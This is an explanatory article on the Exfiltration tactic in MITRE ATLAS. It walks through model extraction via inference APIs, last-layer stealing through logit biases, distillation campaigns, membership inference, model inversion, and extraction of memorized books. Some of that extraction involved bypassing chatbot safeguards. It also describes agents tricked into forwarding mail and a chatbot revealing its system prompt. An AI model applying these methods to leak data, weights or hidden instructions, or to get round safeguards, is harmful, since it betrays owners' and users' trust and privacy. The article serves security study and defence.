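# The Exfiltration tactic in MITRE ATLAS: how models and data are stolen from AI systems

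## What the Exfiltration tactic covers

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of ways people attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes it. The oldest entries date from October 2020. In security, exfiltration means getting stolen data out. In ATLAS, it names a group of attacks, AML.TA0010, which range from copying a model by sending it millions of questions to tricking an email assistant into forwarding its owner's mail.

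### What there is to steal

A machine-learning model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusted during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan for combining them) and suitable computers can run the model, alter it, or study it for weaknesses out of the owner's sight. The training data, the examples from which the model learned, can also be worth stealing because it may have been expensive to collect or may contain medical records or private photographs.

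A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A company that builds a product on a language model usually puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Users normally do not see the system prompt, which may contain know-how a competitor would want. Many assistants can also search a mailbox, read files or look up customer records. A language model with such tools is called an agent, and a thief can try to make it reveal anything it can read.

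Outsiders rarely touch the weights of a commercial model. They send inputs through an inference API, an interface that passes each input to the model and returns the output, and how much it returns makes a large difference to a thief. A classifier that sorts photographs might return a bare label, "cat". It might add a probability for every label it knows. It might even return logits, the raw scores from which the model computes those probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the usual conversion, softmax, gives label i the probability

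pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 10%. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so logits contain slightly more information than probabilities. Both contain far more than a label. A language model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary each time it picks a token. Its interface normally returns only the text, but sometimes it also returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

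### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations", and the catalogue gives security teams a common vocabulary. In both catalogues, a tactic is a goal the attacker has during an attack, such as getting in, staying hidden or getting data out. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique.

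The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics, fourteen of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers gaining the ability to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise on. Exfiltration is fifteenth in the sequence, just before Impact, though real attacks do not always follow that order. ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

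An ATLAS case study describes one attack step by step and labels each step with the technique the attacker used and the tactic it served. In one of the older case studies, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find vulnerabilities, set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud. The team studied the target, logged in with a valid account, found the model file and its training data (Collection), and took both out by ordinary means (Exfiltration). This theft, the fourth of eight steps, let the team use the stolen copy to work out misleading inputs offline. The team then tried these inputs against the live service and finally got past the model with them (Impact).

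MITRE labels each case study as an incident, meaning a real event, or an exercise, meaning a test by researchers. The distinction is a little loose, since the exposure of source code at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, counts as an incident even though security researchers were the ones who got in.

Each technique also has a maturity label. Feasible means researchers have made the attack work in a study, Demonstrated means someone has made it work in an exercise against a realistic system, and Realized means a real attacker has used it. MITRE added a filter for these labels through Secure AI, a project of its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The project also produced guidance for rehearsing attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2026) reports that the initial scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots, which means feeding a chatbot text that it treats as instructions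 when its operator or user did not intend it to.

### The definition and the nine entries

MITRE defines Exfiltration as an attacker trying to "steal AI artifacts or other information about the AI system". These artifacts include weights, datasets and configuration files. According to MITRE, the data may be valuable intellectual property, or it may help the attacker prepare a later attack, as it did in the Azure exercise. The July 2026 release lists six techniques and three sub-techniques under the tactic.

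| Identifier | Name | Maturity | Created | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0024 | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Realized | 2021 | Draws private information out of a model by querying it |
| AML.T0024.000 | Infer Training Data Membership | Feasible | 2021 | Works out whether a given record was in the training data |
| AML.T0024.001 | Invert AI Model | Feasible | 2021 | Reconstructs features of the training data from the model's outputs |
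| AML.T0024.002 | Extract AI Model | Realized | 2021 | Trains a copy on the model's answers |
| AML.T0025 | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Realized | 2021 | Takes data out by ordinary hacking |
| AML.T0056 | Extract LLM System Prompt | Feasible | 2023 | Gets a language model to reveal its hidden instructions |
| AML.T0057 | LLM Data Leakage | Demonstrated | 2023 | Gets a language model to reveal private data |
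| AML.T0077 | LLM Response Rendering | Demonstrated | 2025 | Hides data in a link or image address within the model's reply |
| AML.T0086 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized | 2025 | Gets an agent to send data out with its own tools |

The label on AML.T0024 is easy to misread because the technique's only recorded incident is a case of model extraction, and both sub-techniques that target training data are still labeled Feasible. A technique can also be labeled Feasible even if someone has already carried it out on a product in use. A researcher who found hundreds of exposed control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI agent now named OpenClaw, asked the agent for the file containing its system prompt and received the contents. MITRE filed that step under Discovery, the tactic of learning about a target, so it counts as an example of a different technique and not of AML.T0056.

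The entries' creation dates give a rough history of the subject. The five from May 2021 fit a time when the typical target was a classifier behind an interface, and a thief could query the model or break in and take the file. The two entries on system prompts and language-model leakage followed in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. In 2025 MITRE added entries on response rendering and, in October, agent tools. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list the agent tools entry beside new techniques for discovering an agent's configuration and for collecting data from the services it can reach. In the same update, MITRE renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

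The list may well change again soon. The July 2026 file contains additions or revisions from every month of that year up to its release.

Much of the definition comes from MITRE's older ATT&CK framework. The ATT&CK entry for Exfiltration has the same sentence about techniques for stealing data "from your network". Both definitions also explain that the data usually leaves over the command and control channel, which the intruder uses to control compromised machines, or over an alternative channel, possibly with a limit on the size of each transfer. ATT&CK lists nine techniques under the tactic, including sending data in small chunks, uploading it to cloud storage and carrying it out on a USB drive. ATLAS covers all nine with a single entry, AML.T0025, which refers readers to ATT&CK.

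The tactic's wording fits an intruder with a foothold inside a company, but not someone who copies a model through its public interface, since that person need not break into anything. They collect answers that the service was built to send, any one of which an ordinary customer might have requested, while the weights stay on the owner's machines. An alarm for unusual file transfers would probably miss this, so the owner has to look at who is querying the model, how often, and what they ask for.

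The phrase "information about the AI system" is also too narrow. When an attacker gets an agent to forward its user's email, the attacker steals the user's correspondence, which may have nothing to do with the AI system. The entries in the table show the tactic's scope better than its definition does.

### Where Collection and Impact begin

In MITRE's scheme, Collection covers gathering material before a theft. For example, an attacker might locate a model file in a repository or have an agent pull every row from a customer database. Exfiltration starts when the data goes out to someone who should not have it. The Impact tactic covers harm, and its sub-technique AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) covers the owner's loss once another party has the model or its equivalent.

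One theft can therefore appear under all three tactics. Skyld, a security company, recovered AI models from the Google Photos app for Android. The case study lists gathering the model files from the app under Collection, recovering the models under Exfiltration, and what a competitor could gain under Impact. The Exfiltration step includes encrypted models, which the researchers intercepted after the app had decrypted them.

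MITRE does not apply these boundaries consistently. Researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services by querying them, as AML.T0024.002 describes, but MITRE filed the copying under AI Attack Staging and the resulting loss under Impact, with no Exfiltration step. Trend Micro, another security company, downloaded several terabytes of packaged software from registries that their owners had left open to the internet, and found 1,453 different AI models inside. That case study has no Exfiltration step either. The Clearview AI case has a Collection step, for the videos and access tokens that researchers found in the company's cloud storage, but no Exfiltration step.

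### How many case studies involve exfiltration

The July 2026 release contains 68 case studies, of which 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. At least 23 of them, 6 incidents and at least 17 exercises, include a step under Exfiltration. Incidents make up about a quarter of the Exfiltration cases, as they do of the whole catalogue.

Ordinary hacking (AML.T0025) is the most common route, appearing in at least 11 case studies. Agent tools appear in at least 7, response rendering in at least 5, and LLM Data Leakage and Extract AI Model in at least one each. Two case studies combine two routes. None of the first 64 case studies, by catalogue number, has a step for membership inference, model inversion or system-prompt extraction, which is consistent with the Feasible labels on those three techniques.

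The total leaves out thefts that MITRE filed elsewhere, such as the copying of the translation services, and counts some that did not happen. For example, the ClawdBot researcher could have taken users' private conversations but did not, and MITRE still recorded that possibility as an Exfiltration step.

The six incidents are a mixed group too:

- A counterfeit component of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, sent out files and keys from developers' machines in December 2022.
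- Intruders exploited exposed clusters of computers running Ray, a framework for large AI workloads, from September 2023 or earlier.
- A malware prototype, Skynet, collected files in 2025 but only printed them to its own output.
- LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities attributed to a Russian state-backed group, used a language model to write its commands as it gathered documents in 2025.
- A counterfeit email tool for AI agents copied its users' outgoing messages to a stranger in 2025.
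- Three Chinese AI companies trained their own models on answers from Anthropic's Claude, by Anthropic's account of February 2026.

The Claude case is the only one in which the attackers copied a model by querying it. In the LAMEHUG case, the attackers used AI to steal ordinary documents. Four of the six cases date from June 2025 or later, but that is weak evidence that the rate is rising, because the catalogue depends on what victims and researchers notice and choose to publish.

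## Copying a model by querying it

Security researchers use the term model extraction for two attacks. An attacker may work out a model's weights from its answers, or may collect a large number of answers and train a separate model to give similar ones. MITRE defines AML.T0024.002 as training such a copy. Recovering weights can give an exact result, but so far it has worked only on small models and on one layer of large ones. A trained copy is approximate, but the size of the original is much less of an obstacle. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of training such copies of their models.

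### Solving for the weights of a small model

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The model multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and b), so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as the attacker picks inputs whose equations are independent.

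Suppose the model has two features. The attacker sends the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the service returns 0.50, 0.88 and 0.27. At (0,0) both weights are multiplied by zero, and ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, so b = 0. At (1,0) only w₁ is left, and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, so w₁ ≈ 2. At (0,1) only w₂ is left, and ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, so w₂ ≈ −1. The attacker can now calculate the service's answer to any other input without paying for it. For (1,1) the total is 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73.

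In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried this on models trained on public datasets. Copying a logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The method also worked on small neural networks, although their equations are nonlinear and the attacker has to solve them numerically. A network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly. Decision trees, which pass an input down a series of branches, have no such equation, so the researchers used the confidence score to identify the branch where an input ended up, and changed one feature at a time to find where the score changed.

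They also copied four models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. On Amazon, copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and copying one that predicted income took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and 15 cents. On BigML, a decision tree for credit risk took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, and a larger tree took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. All four copies matched the originals on every input they tested.

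Returning only labels and withholding confidence scores makes a model harder to copy but does not prevent it. An attacker can search for inputs where the label flips, which mark the boundary between two classes, and fit a model to them. For two-class linear models, this took an average of 827 queries to reach 99% agreement with the original and about 2,050 for a near-exact copy, roughly 50 times as many as with confidence scores. Models with more classes took about 100 times as many. Small neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries to reach about 99% agreement on realistic inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that larger query budgets would leave an attacker better off than an honest customer.

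### The last layer of a language model

These methods do not scale to large language models, which are far bigger and more complicated, and whose inputs are tokens that an attacker cannot change by small amounts. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from the model's output layer.

To pick a token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector g. It then multiplies g by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits, z = W·g. The hidden size h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

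A toy model with five tokens and a hidden size of 2 shows why this matters. Let the rows of W be (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,−1) and (−1,3), and suppose that three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (2,1). The attacker sees only the logits:

- Prompt A: (1, 0, 1, 2, −1)
- Prompt B: (0, 1, 1, −1, 3)
- Prompt C: (2, 1, 3, 3, 1)

The logits for C are twice those for A plus those for B. The logits for any other prompt will also be a mixture of those for A and B, because the model computes all five from a hidden vector of only two numbers. If the attacker stacks the lists of logits from many prompts into a matrix, its rank (the size of the largest set of lists in which none is a mixture of the others) is 2, which is the hidden size.

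Rounding errors obscure the number of independent directions in a real model's outputs, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The strengths drop sharply after the last real direction, and the attacker counts the directions before the drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop appeared once the researchers had sent slightly more than 2,048 queries. On GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 dimensions instead of the official 768, and found that the model uses only that many.

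The same decomposition recovers the matrix W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. This ambiguity is unavoidable because W·g = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g) for any such G. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden vector would leave every logit unchanged.

Commercial services did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was most likely without the bias. They took the difference in log-probability between each of the four and this reference token, then subtracted the bias to get each token's logit relative to the reference token's. They repeated this across the vocabulary to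 get the whole list.

OpenAI allowed the researchers to test five of its models and confirmed the sizes they found. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the figures for GPT-3.5.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
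| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer support the queries the attack relied on. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped it. Even when they could see only the winning token, the researchers could recover each logit with about four queries by adjusting the logit biases until another token won.

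The attack stops at the last layer because only that layer is a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers apply non-linear functions between their multiplications, so their weights do not show up as a simple pattern in the logits. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that no method could, because of how the outputs depend on them. The last layer alone is of little use to a competitor, but it reveals the hidden size, which gives a rough idea of the total number of weights. Carlini and colleagues suggest that having this layer could also make other attacks easier.

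### Training a copy on the answers

A competitor can build a working product without the original weights, as the Berkeley exercise on translation services (AML.CS0005) showed in 2020. For *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations and trained their own model on each set. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a human one.

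| English to German | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 |

The copies, which were trained on news, also stayed within 0.9 points of the originals on transcripts of talks. For Nepali to English, the copy of Google's system scored 22.0 against Google's 22.1, while the best public system scored 15.1. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the English–German data cost as little as $10. In trials on their own models, the copy worked almost as well when its architecture differed from the original's, or when the queries came from a different kind of text, though it then needed more queries.

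The researchers also used the copies to attack the real service. They looked for inputs that fooled a copy, then tried them on the original, where between 11% and 23% also worked. In one case, changing 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help made the German translation give the temperature as 22°C.

ATLAS also includes a case of researchers replicating a model without querying it (AML.CS0007). OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. Researchers at Brown University rebuilt the model from OpenAI's published description and open-source materials, so limits on the inference API would not have stopped them.

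### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Training one language model on the answers of another is called distillation, and AI companies routinely do it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

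Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, so that a model could be trained on the reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

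Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It also competes with the three firms, and it used the same statement to argue for export controls on chips. But other American companies made similar complaints around the same time. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, and a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods. ASIS International reported that a White House memo in April alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign from China that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

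In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, along with the three companies Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

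Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek gathered data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But they list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, among the models DeepSeek copied. DeepSeek cannot have trained the original R1 on either. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody would need a false account to query it. These problems do not refute the main accusation, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on DeepSeek's list, were available early enough, but they are a good reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was trained on which.

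China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique.

Anthropic and the US agencies both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the dispute is about permission. Fortune (2026) treated it as a question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complains that the accounts were fraudulent and that the firms broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China. The agencies also refer to breaches of terms of use. Nobody alleges that the firms took weights in these campaigns, and the owners still have their models. "Theft" is therefore a looser description than "breach of terms", although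 MITRE counts the result as theft of intellectual property. The Decoder reported the complaints with some irony, presumably because Google and OpenAI trained their own models on other people's work.

It is also unclear how much the copies gained from distillation. Anthropic writes that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, but gives no figure for any of the three firms. The agencies' summary mentions much shorter development times and lower costs, also without numbers. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data acquired by distillation, but that does not show how much worse the model would have been without the data. Just Security concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may well be right, but the disclosures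 it cites are evidence that the firms used distillation, not that it helped them. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the firms can do. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model at least suggests that it found the answers useful.

### Defences and their limits

MITRE recommends that services return no more than the application needs, for instance by withholding or rounding confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used labels alone. Withholding scores altogether multiplied the number of queries needed but did not prevent copying. The measure does very little against distillation, because the copy is trained on the text of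 the answers, which is what the customer pays for. The Berkeley team, for example, worked from translations without any probabilities.

Query limits can miss both small and very large attacks. MITRE acknowledges that they may not protect against attacks that need few requests, such as copying a logistic regression with 41 queries. A very large campaign can stay under the limits by spreading its requests across accounts. Anthropic's totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily reach.

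The owner can instead look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and for accounts that share payment methods or act in coordination. The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price. But resellers mix copying queries with unrelated customers' requests, and they replace accounts as fast as Anthropic bans them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Because the campaigns also spread across companies and cloud platforms, the agencies want providers to share what they see. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out that pooling users' queries for this kind of monitoring creates privacy risks.

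The remaining option is to alter the answers. Wallace and colleagues had their system generate 100 alternative translations of each sentence and return one that was still accurate but would push a copy's training in the wrong direction. In one setting, the copy's score fell from 34.5 to 32.7, while the original's fell from 34.6 to 33.8. This gave the original a lead of about one point, but it required extra computing and made translations slightly worse for every customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing answers only for suspected distillers, which spares most customers but gives anyone wrongly suspected worse answers without warning. The agencies also report that the firms collecting answers already check their quality for signs of such countermeasures.

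## Learning about training data from a model's answers

A model's answers can also reveal its training data. An attacker can use membership inference to learn whether a record they already hold was in that data. Model inversion shows what a certain kind of training record looks like. Extraction of memorized text reveals the most, because it recovers passages almost word for word. Researchers have used it to extract most of a novel from commercial language models.

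### Membership inference

Revealing that someone's record was in a training set can itself harm them. If a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the data learns that the neighbour has HIV.

Models tend to give slightly more confident answers for records from their training data than for similar new ones. To judge how much confidence suggests that a record was in the training data, the attacker needs a comparison. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) used shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can collect its answers for records inside and outside its training set and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then give this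 classifier the target's answer for the record in question. The researchers' tests included models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

However, some records, such as a neat handwritten 7, get a confident answer from any model, whether or not they were in its training data. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), accounts for this by making a separate comparison for each record. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and notes each model's score for that record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group of scores and works out under which curve the target model's score is more likely.

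Suppose that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 5 for models trained with the record and 3 for models trained without it. The target's score is 5.5. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

exp(−(5.5 − 5)²/2) / exp(−(5.5 − 3)²/2) = exp(−0.125 + 3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

A score of 5.5 is therefore about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The chance that the record was in the training data also depends on how likely the attacker thought this was before seeing the score. If the attacker's initial estimate was 1 in 1,000, the score raises it to only about 1 in 50.

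For the same reason, researchers measure these attacks at a very low false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags. If an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, a false-positive rate of 1% means that the attack wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Even if it also catches every member, about half of the people it flags were not in the data. An attack that identifies a few members with near certainty can be a more serious threat than one that does slightly better than chance on everyone.

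### The dispute over large language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. They reported each attack's AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and no attack got above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code.

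They suggested two reasons. A language model is trained on most passages only about once, among billions of others, so each leaves little trace. Text inside and outside the training set also overlaps, since people repeat themselves and quote each other. In biomedical papers outside the training set, an average of 41% of seven-word sequences also appeared in it.

Other studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many of their benchmarks took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. An attack can score well on such a benchmark by distinguishing older texts from newer ones. When Duan and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC of their best attack on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on WikiMIA, a popular benchmark of this kind,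 a simple word-counting classifier identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate without using the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences of this sort in most of the newer benchmarks it checked.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model partway through training. They treated passages it had already processed as members and passages it had not yet processed as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups did not differ in date or topic. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

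These attacks all used fairly little compute, so a stronger one might have worked. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights to run the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models per target. The attack clearly beat guessing, but under typical training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeating the training data made the attack more effective. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

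*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models and the order in which it used that data. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-weight model, replacing some of the original text with new documents. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert. They could then compare their model with the institute's own, which was trained on the same data except for the replacements, whereas a real attacker would not have such a good comparison.

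For documents that the model saw once, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source of text raised this to 31.4%, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. Attacks without a comparison model stayed within 0.07 of chance. The model also became better at predicting arXiv papers that the researchers had never inserted, presumably because it had trained on similar ones. This improvement was larger than the effect of inserting a particular paper, so an attacker without matched documents could easily conclude that the model had trained on a paper when it had only trained on others like it.

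Groups of documents are much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a collection was in the training data. It took 87 pairs when the comparison was a publicly available earlier version of the model. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that these attacks work on language models only when the tester has several documents. The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less than they seem to. A single document that a large model was trained on only once usually can't be detected. A publisher may well be able to show that a developer used its articles if it has dozens of them, along with comparable articles that were certainly not in the data.

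### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker starts with a label and works back to an input. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) did this with face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. Their target model took a photograph and returned a confidence score for each person it was trained to recognize. The attacker picks a name, starts from a blank or arbitrary image, works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the confidence for that name, and makes them. After many rounds, the image can come to resemble the person.

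The image need not match any photograph in the training data. If a class contains two records, with the values 2 and 8, and the model's confidence is highest at the middle of the class, the search will end at 5, which matches neither record. In a face recognition model, each class is one person, so even a blurred average of their photographs may identify them. If the class were "malignant tumour" and contained scans from thousands of patients, the average would reveal little about any of them.

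MITRE's entry also mentions reconstructing sensitive features. An attacker who knows everything about a patient except one trait can try each possible value and see which fits the model's output best. Whether this leaks training data is debatable. If the model has learned that smokers tend to get a certain disease, the same method may work equally well for people whose records were not in the training data.

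### Why both attacks are still labelled Feasible

Neither attack appears in the first 64 case studies, which fits the label Feasible. The label probably also reflects how little a thief stands to gain. Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already, and model inversion may produce only an average. The attacks also need information that many services withhold. Attacks on language models use the probability of every token in a document. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, but a chatbot normally does not show them.

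The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks, because the queries look like ordinary use, nothing goes missing, and the people in the training data couldn't notice. Incidents may also go unrecorded because the people with the best reasons to use membership inference are authors and auditors, whom MITRE is unlikely to count as attackers. MITRE recommends that owners try both attacks on their own systems, and publishing such a test could supply the missing case study.

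### Extracting memorized text

ATLAS places memorized training text under LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), together with leaks from connected data sources. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) gave the first large demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had GPT-2 generate a great deal of text, then used membership inference to pick out the passages most likely to be copies of training data. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this work recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, some of them rare and sensitive.

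Chatbots are harder to attack in this way because they reply to a text instead of continuing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to make ChatGPT drop its usual behaviour, which recovered over 10,000 passages of its training data for about $200. The researchers could not see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words) that exactly matched a large collection of text from the web.

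The length matters because a good model can guess short phrases it has never seen. Even if a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the chance of 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used this calculation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) to test 200 books on 14 models with public weights. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and counted the next 50 as memorized if their combined probability was at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from its first few words.

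Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tested commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave a model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Safeguards bypassed |
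|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures come from the best single runs under different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. The researchers chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized, yet most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. They told the companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later. All four models now have successors, to which the figures may not apply.

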